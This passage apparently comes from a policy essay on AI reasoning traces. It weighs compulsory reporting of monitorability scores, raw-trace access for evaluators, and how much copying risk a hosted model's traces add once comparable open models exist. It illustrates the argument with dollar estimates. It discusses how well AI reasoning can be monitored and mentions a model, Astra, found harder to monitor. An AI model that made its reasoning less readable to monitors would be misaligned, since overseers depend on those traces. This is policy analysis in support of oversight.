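Publishing scores creates a different problem, because it can draw scrutiny that a rival avoids by not testing or not publishing. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI attracted a lot of scrutiny by admitting that Astra was harder to monitor, including questions from US Senator Chris Van Hollen. They hope that shared reporting would reassure each company that the others are also making sacrifices to keep their models readable. Reporting would have to be compulsory, or nearly so, because a company with bad results has the most reason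 not to report them.

A rule based on measured risk would also be less effective if each company set its own limits. In the case of dangerous copying, copiers would use traces from the company with the loosest limit, so the other companies' caution would achieve less. Shared limits would help, but companies would still argue over borderline results, as the critic in the forum discussion expects them to do over sabotage tests.

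Giving evaluators raw access is easier for a company to do alone than publishing everything, because the traces stay confidential and rivals can't train on them. The company still pays for the staff time and risks an embarrassing finding, but it gives up much less.

Showing a hosted model's raw traces adds less copying risk if an equally capable open model already shows its reasoning, because a copier can get similar traces from the open model or simply use it instead. In that case, the hosted model's traces might raise the chance of a dangerous copy by only half a percentage point. For the stronger model with less informative traces, the added harm from copying would then fall from $32 million to $8 million, and showing the raw traces would go from a loss of $14 million to a gain of $10 million.

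A rule based on risk should therefore measure how much danger a company's traces would add to what is already available. A company could start by showing summaries and release the raw traces once open models caught up. A much weaker open model wouldn't justify the release, because copiers could still learn more from the company's hosted model. If the company kept its traces secret after open models caught up, it would need a reason other than dangerous copying, such as privacy or its commercial interests.

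Customers might also leave for the open model to get its traces, but evaluators would still need access to the hosted one. An open model could help the public judge published scores, because anyone could run a company's monitorability test on it, read the traces and see whether the scores made sense.
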